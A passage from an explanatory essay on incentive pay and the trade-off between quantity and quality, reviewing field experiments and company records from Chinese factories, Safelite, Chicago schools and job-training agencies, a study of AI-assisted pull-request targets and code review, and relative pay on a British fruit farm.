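The target could also account for part of the difference. Under the bonus, piece-rate workers reached it in fewer than a third of their hours, so in most hours the extra speed earned them no bonus. The prediction about base pay assumes that a worker exceeds the target. Hong and colleagues found that their results stay much the same when they exclude the 28.6% of workers who never reached the target, but the remaining sample includes workers who reached it only once or twice.

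Defects may have risen even though the estimated increase isn't significant. On the logarithmic scale, the estimated rise for piece-rate workers is about half as large as for the others, but that estimate is very imprecise. The plain averages, 0.123% and 0.125%, are more reassuring because they are practically the same.

Even with workers on flat pay, the employer might have been happy with the result. For every 100 clocks a worker finished in the letter-only round, she finished about 134 under the bonus. If each clock offers one chance of a mistake, the number of faulty clocks rose from about 2.4 to 4.2. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer comes out ahead unless a fault costs it more than about 18 times what a clock is worth. A crooked label on a wall clock surely costs less than that, though a fault in an alarm device might cost more. Hong and colleagues find that output net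 of defects rose, but they didn't set out to study whether the bonus paid for itself.

### The letter without money

In the session with the 700-part target, the other letter had a greeting, the sentence "Thanks for your unceasing hard work" and a sign-off. Across all sessions, output in the letter-only round was 9.4% above the baseline. The gain was 21.1% on flat pay and a statistically insignificant 1.2% on piece rates. Output was up 8.6% in the first half of the round and 10.2% in the second, so the gain didn't fade within the day.

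Hong and colleagues call this a Hawthorne effect, after the American factory where workers supposedly became more productive because researchers were paying attention to them. Later analysis of the original Hawthorne data doesn't support that story. Workers who got the letter of thanks before they had seen any target improved just as much as those who got it after the bonus round, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from workers still chasing the bonus target.

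This comparison is still weaker than the one between bonus and letter, because every group received a letter after the baseline round. Anything else that raised output after the first day could be mistaken for an effect of being thanked. Hong and colleagues think practice is an unlikely cause, since the workers already knew their jobs.

The letter might show whether people can work faster without making more mistakes. If they can, the extra defects under the bonus come from how workers chose to divide their effort, not from a physical limit. In the logarithmic analysis, the letter had no significant effect on defects, and Hong and colleagues conclude that the production process does not force quality down as speed goes up. In the plain averages, however, the defect rate rose from 0.9% in the baseline round to 1.2% in the letter-only round, a statistically significant increase. So it remains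 unclear whether workers sped up without making more mistakes.

### Data entry with fines for errors

Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, tested a piece rate that also penalized mistakes. They offered internships in Shenzhen through a real data-processing company. Over 200 university students applied for 60 places entering answers from survey questionnaires, and the researchers chose among them by lot. Another firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires for a different project, so a computer could find practically every error by comparing the two sets of entries.

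A second draw assigned the students to a morning or an afternoon shift of three and a half hours. Supervisors checked half of the morning students each day, at random, but only a tenth of the afternoon students. Nobody on either shift knew that the rates differed. For the first seven working days after training, everyone earned 50 yuan a day, and a student whose work had too many errors got a reprimand. For the remaining ten days the pay was a piece rate of 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, with a deduction for errors if a supervisor had checked the work:

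$$\text{pay} = 1.2 \times N \times (1 - 1.5E)$$

Here N is the number of questionnaires and E is the share of entries with errors. A student who completed 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate earned 1.2 × 50 × 0.94 = 56.4 yuan if a supervisor checked her work and 60 yuan if not.

| Shift | Error rate on daily pay | Error rate on piece rate | Words per day on daily pay | Words per day on piece rate |
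|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, 10% checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| Morning, 50% checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

The afternoon students typed 12% more and made slightly more errors per entry, as the multitask model predicts when care goes largely unrewarded. The morning group's output rose by 8% and its errors fell. Heywood and colleagues conclude that employers need not fear piece rates if they combine them with enough monitoring.

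The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The fall in the morning group's error rate isn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference of 0.32 percentage points between the two groups' changes is. No students stayed on daily pay throughout, so some of the extra output may come from practice, after two or three weeks of typing the same kind of form. Practice should help both shifts, though, so it can't easily explain why their error rates changed differently. The time of day is a bigger problem. All the closely checked students worked in the morning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of checking from a difference in how students respond to a piece rate in the morning and in the afternoon.

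The fines were also tiny. A student doing 50 questionnaires who cut her error rate from 4% to 3% saved 0.9 yuan if someone checked her work. Given the chance of a check, her expected saving was 0.45 yuan a day in the morning and 0.09 in the afternoon, while one extra questionnaire paid about 1.2. Students probably didn't calculate these amounts and respond to them precisely. They may have just reacted to knowing that errors now cost money and that supervisors came round often.

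When pay was fixed, close checking seems not to have helped and may have done harm. The closely checked morning group made the same proportion of errors as the afternoon group and typed 20% fewer words. Heywood and colleagues suggest that supervision without any reward demotivated the students, though here too the time of day might have contributed.

The researchers also asked the students about their attitudes. Those who found the work meaningful typed more and made fewer errors under both pay schemes. When supervisors seldom checked, students who had expected higher pay than they got typed more but made more errors than the others. When supervisors checked closely, these students made fewer errors than the others. So the same pay for the same job can distort effort more for some workers than for others.

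### Other experiments that found little harm

Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, studied how the wording of a bonus affects output at a Chinese high-tech manufacturer. The firm was also one of the five in the later Fujian experiment, but in the 2012 study managers could observe the quality of the work. Hossain and List checked whether defects rose with output and found no sign that workers gave up quality to earn a bonus for quantity. In Hong, Hossain and List (2015), *Framing manipulations in contests*, the defect rate fell as output rose, although that bonus depended on how teams performed against each other.

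In an experiment by Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2015), people on a piece rate did higher-quality work than people on a flat wage. Their paper, *Carrots That Look Like Sticks*, tries to explain why the evidence is so mixed for the standard prediction that workers on piece rates neglect quality. As the title hints, a piece rate may look like a threat as well as a reward. A worker who doesn't know how well her employer can check her work might suppose that an employer willing to pay by the piece can catch bad pieces. The piece rate would then change her beliefs about monitoring even if the monitoring itself stayed the same.

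Hong and colleagues list several more experiments in their review. Englmaier, Roider and Sunde (2014), in *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes*, made the piece rate more salient to workers without changing it. Output rose, with no significant change in quality. This design separates the effect of noticing an incentive from the effect of being paid a larger one, but such a mild treatment is less likely to make workers cut corners than a bonus worth 40% of their pay. Hossain and Li (2014) found that workers on a high piece rate improved the quality of their work even though their income didn't depend on quality, apparently to return the employer's generosity. In a data entry study by Kim and Slonim (2012), a high flat wage also improved quality and left quantity unchanged.

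Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) ran an experiment on academics who referee papers submitted to the *Journal of Public Economics*, paying some of them for sending in their reports before the deadline. Referees send the editor, who knows their names, a recommendation on whether to publish, and they write an anonymous report for the paper's authors. According to Hong and colleagues, the payment made referees significantly faster and left the quality of their recommendations unchanged, but their reports to the authors became slightly shorter. Only the anonymous part of the work shrank, though a shorter report may be just as good.

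In schools, too, Hong and colleagues report little sign of harm. They cite experiments in Kenya and India in which teachers earned more if their students did well on certain measures. Students improved on those measures and did no worse on the ones that didn't affect pay. The sources are Kremer, Glewwe and Ilias (2010), *Teacher Incentives*, for Kenya and a paper by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, *Contract Teachers*, for India. Judging by its title, the second paper seems to be more about hiring than performance pay, so the claim about India is less certain. These results also don't necessarily mean that students learned more, since a teacher could produce them by adding some hours of exam practice to an otherwise unchanged course.

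Fryer and Holden (2012) found that paying students for doing well in one area harmed low achievers in other areas, while high achievers showed no such effect. Hong and colleagues doubt that this is a proper test of the theory, because studying benefits the student as well as the person who pays for it.

### How much observability explains

Hong and colleagues think that most earlier experiments found no loss of quality because the employer could observe quality. Even if quality doesn't affect her pay, a worker who expects to stay in her job has reason to protect her reputation. On this view, incentives distort effort only when the neglected work is left out of the pay formula and the employer can't observe it.

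Managers in Fujian knew roughly how many defects their factory produced, but could not see which workers had made them. A worker who hurried therefore shared the blame with everyone else and kept her whole bonus.

Several of the results are consistent with workers maintaining quality when it is monitored or when poor work has consequences for them. Hossain and List worked with the same manufacturer as the Fujian study, and quality held up where managers could see it. The journal referees kept up the work that carried their names. In Shenzhen, the error rates on the two shifts diverged once errors began to cost money. Heywood and colleagues also describe two other experiments with similar results. In Malawi, Guiteras and Jack (2012) found that monitoring led piece-rate workers to improve quality but produce somewhat less. Shi (2010) randomly assigned tree thinners to an hourly wage or a piece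 rate. The piece-rate workers did more without lowering quality, but anyone whose sampled trees fell below standard had to redo them.

In Shi's case, workers lost their own time over a bad tree, so the visibility of their mistakes may not have been enough by itself to protect quality. The first seven days in Shenzhen support the same conclusion. Supervisors checked half of one group and a tenth of the other, errors cost neither group any money, and the two made mistakes at the same rate. The risk of a reprimand evidently had little effect on students on a four-week internship. Visibility therefore seems to protect quality mainly when bad work leads to a fine, a repeat of the work or a worse chance of keeping the job.

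Other results don't fit so well. In Fujian, quality was just as hidden from managers in the piece-rate sessions as in the flat-wage sessions, yet the defect rate in the piece-rate sessions hardly changed. The workers in Hossain and Li's study improved quality even though it earned them nothing, which looks more like gratitude than fear of discovery. Hong and colleagues question how far some of the studies in which quality held up apply to ordinary jobs, because those studies used temporary or irregular workers. But temporary workers have less of a reputation to protect than permanent ones, so if anything they should have been more careless about quality.

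The two studies at the same manufacturer differed in their tasks and bonuses as well as in what managers could see, so the contrast between them is not a controlled comparison.

 

A cleaner test would offer every worker the same bonus for quantity, tell a random half that inspectors can trace each defect to its maker, and inspect everybody's work. None of these experiments did that. Heywood and colleagues came closest, but in their study the amount of checking varied by shift, and checking came with a fine once the piece rate began. Observability is probably a large part of the explanation, but the size of the bonus, how much a worker can speed up, and her attitude to the employer also matter.

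### What a few days can't show

Each worker in Fujian had the bonus for a single day and learned from the letter that the programme was short-term. The response could be larger than under a permanent scheme, because workers can keep up a faster pace for a day and have good reason to use an offer that won't return. It could also be smaller, because workers need time to find out which steps they can safely skip. Even within the experiment, the order of the rounds made a noticeable difference. Among workers on flat pay, those who got the bonus in the first round after the baseline raised their output by 35% on the logarithmic scale, and those who got it in the second round raised theirs by 62%.

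Managers had no time to react either. Even a sample of 5% would reveal a lasting rise in defects after some weeks, and managers could then inspect more closely or start recording who had made what. They might also raise the target once they saw how fast people could work. Workers who expect that tend to hold back from the start, but they have no reason to when the offer lasts only one day.

Over a longer period, piece rates would also change the workforce. Heywood and colleagues filled their places by lot, whereas a real employer on piece rates attracts people who like being paid that way. At the end of the internship, 77% of the students said they preferred the piece rate. Students who found the work meaningful were more likely to prefer it, and they made fewer errors than average. But students who had expected higher pay also tended to prefer it, and they made more errors under loose checking.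 These results make it hard to guess whether a firm that switched to piece rates would end up with more careful workers or less careful ones.

In these factories, only the Fujian workers already on piece rates had long experience of being paid for quantity, and they made very few mistakes. They may have learned to be both fast and careful, or careless workers may have left. Wedging a part into a clock module may also be easier to do without mistakes than packing a clock.

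## Evidence from company and administrative records

When a company changes how it pays workers, its records often show what they produced before and after. These records may cover several years, so they can include changes that the study of one-day bonuses in Fujian couldn't capture, such as slow workers leaving or managers changing the rules. But the company didn't assign the new scheme at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

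The usual solution is to compare workers whose pay scheme changed with similar workers whose scheme stayed the same. Suppose the installers at one depot of a windshield company move from hourly wages to piece rates in March, and their output rises from 2.5 windshields a day to 3.4. At another depot, still on hourly wages, output rises from 2.5 to 2.7 over the same months, perhaps because loose gravel has cracked more windshields. Subtracting the second change from the first gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 windshields a day as the effect of the piece rate. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that output at both depots would have changed by the same amount without the piece rate, which is wrong if the first depot also got a better manager in March.

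The method can also mislead when the workforce changes. Suppose one installer at a depot fits two windshields a day and another fits four, for an average of three. The slower one leaves because piece rates would cut her pay, and the company replaces her with someone who fits four. The average rises by a third, though nobody works any faster. Researchers can avoid this by following the same individuals through the change in pay, but then they learn only about those who stayed, who may be the people piece rates suit best.

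Neither comparison can show what happened to work that nobody recorded. If the company didn't record leaks, a researcher can't tell whether the faster installers caused more of them.

### Faster work, and who pays for mistakes

The best-known study of this kind, Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used the records of Safelite Glass, a large American company that gradually moved its windshield installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. The version published in 2000 reports that output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from individual installers doing more than they had on hourly pay. The rest came mainly from the company attracting and keeping more productive workers.

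Lazear's earlier working paper gives a range of about 20% to 36%, depending on what he holds constant. A difference of 0.36 on a log scale is a rise of about 43%, so the top of that range and the later 44% may be the same estimate in different units.

A better workforce was as useful to Safelite as a harder-working one, and the company's profits also rose. But only how individual installers changed matters for the multitask problem, so crediting the whole 44% to extra effort would overestimate how strongly the piece rate pushed people to hurry.

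New managers had taken over before the change, and they might have raised output in other ways. Because the switch was gradual, some installers were still on hourly wages when others already had piece rates, and both groups worked for the new managers. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of piece rates from that of the new managers, but it would help less if the managers had started with the branches they expected to improve most.

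Safelite's installers probably had time to spare. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a Harvard Business School case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, quotes the chief executive's complaint that installers fitted only two and a half windshields in an eight-hour day, though each took an hour, not counting travel. An installer with that much spare time can fit more windshields without spending less time on each.

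The installers also had a reason to be careful. According to the educational website Living Economics, an installer who did a shoddy job had to fix it at his own expense, and a computer system linked every job to whoever did it. Suppose a careful job takes 60 minutes and fails 2% of the time, a hasty one takes 54 minutes and fails 15% of the time, and redoing a failed job takes an hour. If the company paid for repairs, haste would raise an installer's hourly earnings by 11%. If he had to redo failed jobs without pay, a careful job would take 60 + 0.02 × 60 = 61.2 minutes on average and a hasty one 54 + 0.15 × 60 = 63, so haste would lower his hourly earnings by about 3%.

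In the multitask model, this rule adds a separate incentive for care. It is also much harsher than the fines for data entry in Shenzhen, where a student risked less than one yuan by letting her error rate rise by a percentage point. Safelite didn't have to inspect every car, because customers would come back with the faults they noticed, such as a leak in heavy rain. The rule works less well for faults that customers can't see, such as a weak bond between glass and frame, which may not show up until a crash.

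Safelite's experience shows that a piece rate can raise output a great deal when the pay scheme also penalizes workers for bad work. It isn't evidence of what would happen if an employer paid for quantity and ignored quality.

### Giving up piece rates

About 30% of American manufacturers used piece rates in the 1930s, and the practice has declined since. Freeman and Kleiner (2005), in *The Last American Shoe Manufacturers*, studied a company that switched from piece rates to hourly pay. It also reorganized its factory for continuous flow production, in which each shoe goes straight from one worker to the next instead of waiting in a pile. The company's profits rose even though productivity fell.

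In an earlier version of the paper, Freeman and Kleiner (1998) explain how this was possible. The company spent less on hourly wages, monitoring and insurance for workplace injuries. It also held smaller inventories and could introduce new styles more easily. As a made-up example, suppose a worker on piece rates makes 10 pairs an hour and costs the company 15 dollars an hour, of which 12 are wages, 2 insurance and 1 inspection. Labour then costs 1.50 dollars a pair. If she makes only 9 pairs an hour on hourly pay but costs 12 dollars in total, labour costs about 1.33 dollars a pair.

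Several of these savings concern things a piece rate doesn't measure. A worker who ignores her aching wrists earns more this week, and the employer pays part of the cost later through its insurance. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that workmen on generous piece rates "are very apt to overwork themselves". A worker on piece rates also earns more by finishing parts before the next person is ready for them, and those parts end up as inventory. The fall in monitoring costs suggests that someone had to check the work when workers were paid by the piece. The shoes may also have improved, as the multitask model predicts, but that would be only one of several benefits.

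The study can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of the new production line. Freeman and Kleiner point out that changes in personnel policy often come as part of a larger package, a point the Bureau of Labor Statistics summarized in *Productivity down, costs down?* (2005). Continuous flow, for example, probably did more than hourly wages to reduce inventories. It may not make sense to ask what each change would have done alone. A worker on a continuous line can't go faster than the person before her, so a piece rate could do little to speed her up.

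Quebec's government changed doctors' pay without reorganizing their work in this way. Fee-for-service is a piece rate, because a doctor earns a fee for each consultation or procedure. In 1999 the government offered an alternative that combined a fixed daily payment with a reduced fee for each service. *Physicians' multitasking and incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) examines how doctors who accepted it changed their work.

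These doctors provided 6.15% fewer billable services and spent 2.57% fewer hours on them. Since services fell by more than hours, the average time per service rose:

$$\frac{1 - 0.0257}{1 - 0.0615} - 1 \approx 3.81\%$$

Time spent on teaching and administration, for which fee-for-service paid nothing, rose by 7.9%. When the reward for measured work fell, workers did less of it and more of their other work, the reverse of the pattern in the Fujian experiment.

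However, the new scheme both lowered the fee for each service and paid a daily rate that covered hours spent on teaching, so either change might explain the extra teaching. Dumont and colleagues also call the longer time per service only a *potential* exchange of quantity for quality. A longer consultation may be more thorough or just less hurried. Data on whether patients recovered or came back with the same complaint would be better evidence of quality.

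Doctors could also choose whether to switch to the daily payment, and some may have switched because they were about to take on more teaching anyway. Comparing each doctor with her own past doesn't correct for this, because it removes only lasting differences between doctors, such as a general liking for teaching.

### Catching false results

A doctor who spends more time with each patient still reports the number of services accurately, but sometimes people falsify the number they report. They usually try to hide this, so researchers have to infer it from patterns that honest work would be unlikely to produce.

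Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used grade 3 to 7 results from the Iowa Test, a standardized multiple-choice test, to look for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had altered their pupils' answer sheets. Their algorithm detects unexpected swings in a class's scores and unlikely patterns of answers. Altering an answer sheet teaches a pupil nothing, so it is suspicious when a class's scores rise sharply one year and fall the next. A teacher in a hurry may also fill in the same run of correct answers on many sheets, so that pupils who missed easy questions all get the same hard ones right.

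Suppose each of 25 pupils has an even chance of getting each of six questions right, and they answer independently. The chance that at least 15 of them get all six right is less than one in a billion billion. But pupils taught the same lessons don't answer independently, and an excellent teacher can produce a leap in scores. Matching answers and a leap in scores are much harder to explain away when they appear together.

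Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurs in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. Their algorithm would probably miss a teacher who gave a few hints or some extra time.

Their second paper, *Catching Cheating Teachers*, reports a test of the algorithm using a closely monitored retest of more than 100 classrooms in 2002. Scores dropped sharply in the classrooms that the algorithm had picked out as likely cheats, while classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. This strongly supports the method, because an honest and a dishonest class can have the same average score on the original test. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* describes both papers.

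Jacob and Levitt also find that cheating responds strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. They are especially critical of "bright line" rules, which attach a reward or punishment to a cut-off. In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who scored below a set level and putting schools on probation if too few of their pupils read at the national norm. Altering a few answer sheets could lift a school just below such a line over it, but would gain nothing for a school far above it. Levitt, quoted in Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, said that neither side in the debate over high-stakes testing had worried about outright cheating.

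Under the Job Training Partnership Act, American job training agencies typically received more money if they met their performance standards, one of which was the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. Agencies had some freedom to decide when a trainee had officially left, so they could improve their measured results without falsifying any individual record.

Suppose the standard is 60% and 100 people have finished their training by the end of the year, of whom 57 have jobs. If the agency reports everyone, its rate is 57% and it gets nothing. If it keeps eight of the jobless trainees on its books until next year, its rate is 57/92, or 62%. An agency with 80 of 100 trainees in jobs is tempted to do the opposite. It can report 33 more jobless trainees this year and still reach 80/133, just over 60%, so that they don't lower its rate next year.

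This kind of timing can be detected in the records. If an agency simply reported people as they finished, the delay wouldn't depend on whether they had found work or on how close the agency was to its target. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether such strategic reporting was only an accounting matter or took staff time and other resources away from productive work. They found that it had a negative effect on the organization's true goal.

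In *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, Courty and Marschke distinguish accounting manipulation, which has no effect on the organization, from gaming, which raises measured performance and does harm. A manager who moves a date on a form is gaming because the change affects the programme's goal, even though it might look like accounting manipulation.

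Researchers can test for gaming without knowing which trick to look for. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compare how closely a performance measure tracks the organization's true goal before and after the measure is tied to incentives. They treat a fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming, and their data from a public organization fit that pattern. The method tests directly for Goodhart's law, but it needs a good measure of the true goal. It could also give a false alarm if an incentive led weak agencies to improve honestly until nearly all agencies had similar results, since the correlation could then fall just because the measure varied less.

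Even an accurate count of jobs might not have shown whether the training worked, because most of the standards measured how trainees were doing when they left, not how much the programme had helped them. An agency could therefore do well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Heckman and colleagues call this "cream skimming" and find that it was an important feature of the programme. They also find that eligibility rules and people's own choices helped determine who took part, so trainees' success doesn't prove that an agency picked them to improve its statistics.

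Courty describes a cycle in which the federal agency in charge set performance measures, local managers learned to game them, and the agency revised the measures when it found out, possibly leading to new gaming.

### A target for merged code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company announced a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months with the help of AI. The company officially measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

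| Measure | Before the mandate | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

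The company reached its target in the tenth month. By its own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, the increase was 2.31 times.

He and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the target, because everyone got it on the same day. They instead estimate the effect of AI use by comparing developers who started using AI tools with colleagues in the same months whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and then kept growing with use. At the level of use in April 2026, their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. Two estimators that compare users only with people who haven't started yet give average effects of about 14% to 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level. AI use therefore probably raised the count, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

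#### Did developers just inflate the count?

Developers evidently didn't increase their number of pull requests by splitting work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got bigger and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Routine maintenance doesn't explain the increase either. At the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests for new features had risen 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all types. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the increase.

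He and colleagues add that a response to pressure should have appeared among everyone soon after the announcement, but output hardly changed then and rose as each developer adopted AI. This argument is weaker than the others. Padding a count by hand takes work, but an AI tool can produce the padding with almost no effort, so gaming might start when a developer gets the tool, just as real gains would. The researchers accept that the main alternative explanation is a change in behaviour that starts exactly at adoption. They also point out that AI may write more verbose code, so more lines don't necessarily mean more work.

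#### Quality and review

Some measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change declined slightly. Compared with other changes, AI-authored changes were not followed by more bug fixes relative to new features from the same developer in the same part of the company's code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%. The proposals could be worse, or developers could be trying more things because each attempt takes little effort.

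The larger change was in review. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99, a ninefold increase, and the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. Unlike the clock worker in the multitask model, who neglects care, reviewers apparently didn't neglect this work in absolute terms. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. But there was far more code to review, and many of the pull requests without written comments got a silent approval or an automated check.

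The flat measures of quality are less reassuring because people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, and a fault has to be noticed before anyone can undo it. He and colleagues also had no data on service failures, on how hard the code will be to maintain or on what the new features were worth. The count of pull requests leaves out design, meetings and mentoring, as well as the cost of the tools. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, the main AI tool, went from 42 to 856 dollars between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

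Code review is under strain elsewhere too, so the target may not be the cause. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people account for it. One group of heavy AI users, which the paper calls "fleet operators", had a review rate below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so their work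 was already reviewed less often than that of typical contributors.

### Ranking staff by AI use

Some companies, or their employees, have measured how much staff use AI, usually by counting tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about four characters. A Meta employee built a ranking called "Claudeonomics", according to Fortune (2026), citing The Information. It tracked more than 85,000 people, displayed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The people tracked used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to The Decoder, or an average of about 700 million each. Some left AI agents running for hours to raise their token counts.

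The ranking closed two days after the news broke. Its creator blamed the closure on the leak of its data, and Meta told Fortune that it hadn't asked for the closure. Meta had a separate official dashboard for software engineers, and its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. The ranking's titles were a joke, but employees had some reason to think their AI use might matter to their careers.

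Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported in May 2026 that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. 404 Media reported that some cheated to do better in performance reviews and that Amazon shut the ranking down. According to Fortune, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Salesforce has also had a ranking, in which teams compete for small trophies.

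These are press reports that rely largely on unnamed employees. They establish that some people inflated their numbers, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the total was waste, whereas Jacob and Levitt did estimate the extent of cheating in schools. High spending isn't evidence of padding. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune, but that money might all have gone to useful work.

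Token counts are a particularly poor measure of output because they record a cost. A consultant who writes filler still delivers a longer report, but an agent that runs all night on a pointless task only adds to the employer's bill.

DORA, a research programme on software teams, sees some value in ranking developers by token use, because it can get hesitant developers to try AI tools. In a study by He and colleagues, developers who used AI more heavily also increased their output more, though productive people may simply use it more. But the company they studied had merged code as its official target. Once a company ranks people by tokens, some of the heaviest users will be those who left an agent running, and heavy use will be a weaker sign of who gets work done.

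## Relative pay compared with piece rates

The AI rankings at Meta and Amazon gave employees a reason to care how they compared with their colleagues. Relative pay does the same with money, so workers also benefit when their colleagues produce less.

### Prizes, luck and sabotage

Suppose two fruit pickers compete for a daily prize. How much each picks depends on her effort and on luck, such as how much fruit is in her row. The difference in luck between them is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10 kilograms. If they work equally hard, each wins half the time. Because that range spans 20 kilograms, picking one extra kilogram through effort raises a picker's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If the winner gets £20 more than the loser, the extra kilogram is worth £1 to her on average, the same as on a piece rate of £1 per kilogram.

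In general, when two equal rivals compete,

$$\text{value of one more unit of effort} = (W_1 - W_2) \times g(0)$$

where W₁ and W₂ are the winner's and loser's pay and g(0) is the probability density of a difference in luck of exactly zero, here 1/20. This is the core of Lazear and Rosen's analysis. If workers don't mind risk, an employer can match the effort that a piece rate produces by choosing the right gap between the prizes. The gap has to be larger when luck matters more. If the difference in luck could be anything from −20 to +20 kilograms, the farm would need a gap of £40.

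If rain reduces each picker's harvest by 10 kilograms, the same picker still wins. A tournament therefore appeals to workers who dislike risk when most of their luck is shared. But it makes their pay riskier when luck mostly varies from worker to worker, because a little bad luck can lose someone the whole prize.

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) pointed out that a worker can also win by reducing her rival's output. If a picker tips a kilogram of her rival's fruit into a ditch, her chance of winning rises by the same 5 percentage points, so the sabotage is worth £1 to her as well. A bigger prize encourages both effort and sabotage, so Lazear concluded that employers may do better to pay competing workers more equally.

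In a made-up example, a kilogram of fruit is worth £1 to the farm. Picking e extra kilograms costs a picker e²/20 pounds in effort, and destroying s kilograms of her rival's fruit costs her s²/5 pounds in trouble and risk. If the winner is paid £20 more than the loser, each picker adds 10 kilograms and destroys 2.5. The surplus, which is the value of the surviving extra fruit minus the pickers' costs, is £1.25 per picker. If the gap is £12, each adds 6 kilograms and destroys 1.5, and the surplus rises to £2.25. A piece rate of £1 per kilogram gives pickers no reason to destroy anything, and the surplus is £5.

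Workers gain much less from sabotage under linear relative pay in a large group. Destroying a kilogram of one colleague's fruit lowers the average of 40 pickers by only a fortieth of a kilogram. But a picker who works harder still lowers everyone else's pay.

Neither kind of relative pay rewards unmeasured work. Suppose Ana and Ben can each pick 50 kilograms a day carefully, or 60 if they bruise some of the fruit, and nobody can trace a bruise to the picker. The farm pays either £0.80 per kilogram or £40 times the picker's output divided by the average output.

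| Scheme | Picker | Both careful | Only Ana hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Ana | £40.00 | £48.00 | £48.00 |
| Piece rate | Ben | £40.00 | £40.00 | £48.00 |
| Relative pay | Ana | £40.00 | £43.64 | £40.00 |
| Relative pay | Ben | £40.00 | £36.36 | £40.00 |

If avoiding the tiredness from hurrying is worth £2 to Ana, she'll hurry under either scheme, whatever Ben does. Hurrying earns her an extra £8 on the piece rate and £3.64 under relative pay, but relative pay reduces the gain only because her own output counts for half of the average. Among 40 pickers, she would earn an extra £7.76, nearly as much as on the piece rate.

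When both workers hurry under relative pay, they tire themselves out for the same £40 they would have earned if both had taken care. They would be better off if they could agree to slow down, and workers on a British fruit farm seem to have done something like that.

### A fruit farm that changed its pay scheme

The farm paid its pickers by a relative scheme for the first half of the 2002 season and then switched to piece rates. The pickers were university students from Eastern and Central Europe who lived on the farm, and their work permits didn't allow them to take other jobs in the country. Bandiera and colleagues studied 142 of them who had worked at least ten days under each scheme. The farm used each picker's bar code to record how much she picked in each field each day. This gave 10,215 records from 22 fields, covering 54 days of relative pay and 54 days of piece rates.

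Under the relative scheme, a picker's pay for the day was

$$\text{pay} = h\,(w + c) \times \frac{y_i}{\bar{y}}$$

where h is her hours, w the minimum wage, c a constant that the managers chose at the start of the season, yᵢ the kilograms she picked per hour and ȳ the average in her field that day. In practice, a supervisor announced a rate per kilogram in the morning and could revise it in the evening so that the average picker earned w + c an hour. Under piece rates, the supervisor still set a new rate each morning but couldn't change it afterwards.

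Average output rose 59%, from 5.01 to 7.98 kilograms an hour, while hours stayed about the same. Bandiera and colleagues summarize their estimates as a rise of at least 50%. Their estimate with the fullest set of controls is a log difference of 0.577, which they reported as 58% in the 2004 version of the paper. As with the defect rates in Fujian, the true percentage is larger. It is 78%, the figure they gave in the version published in 2005.

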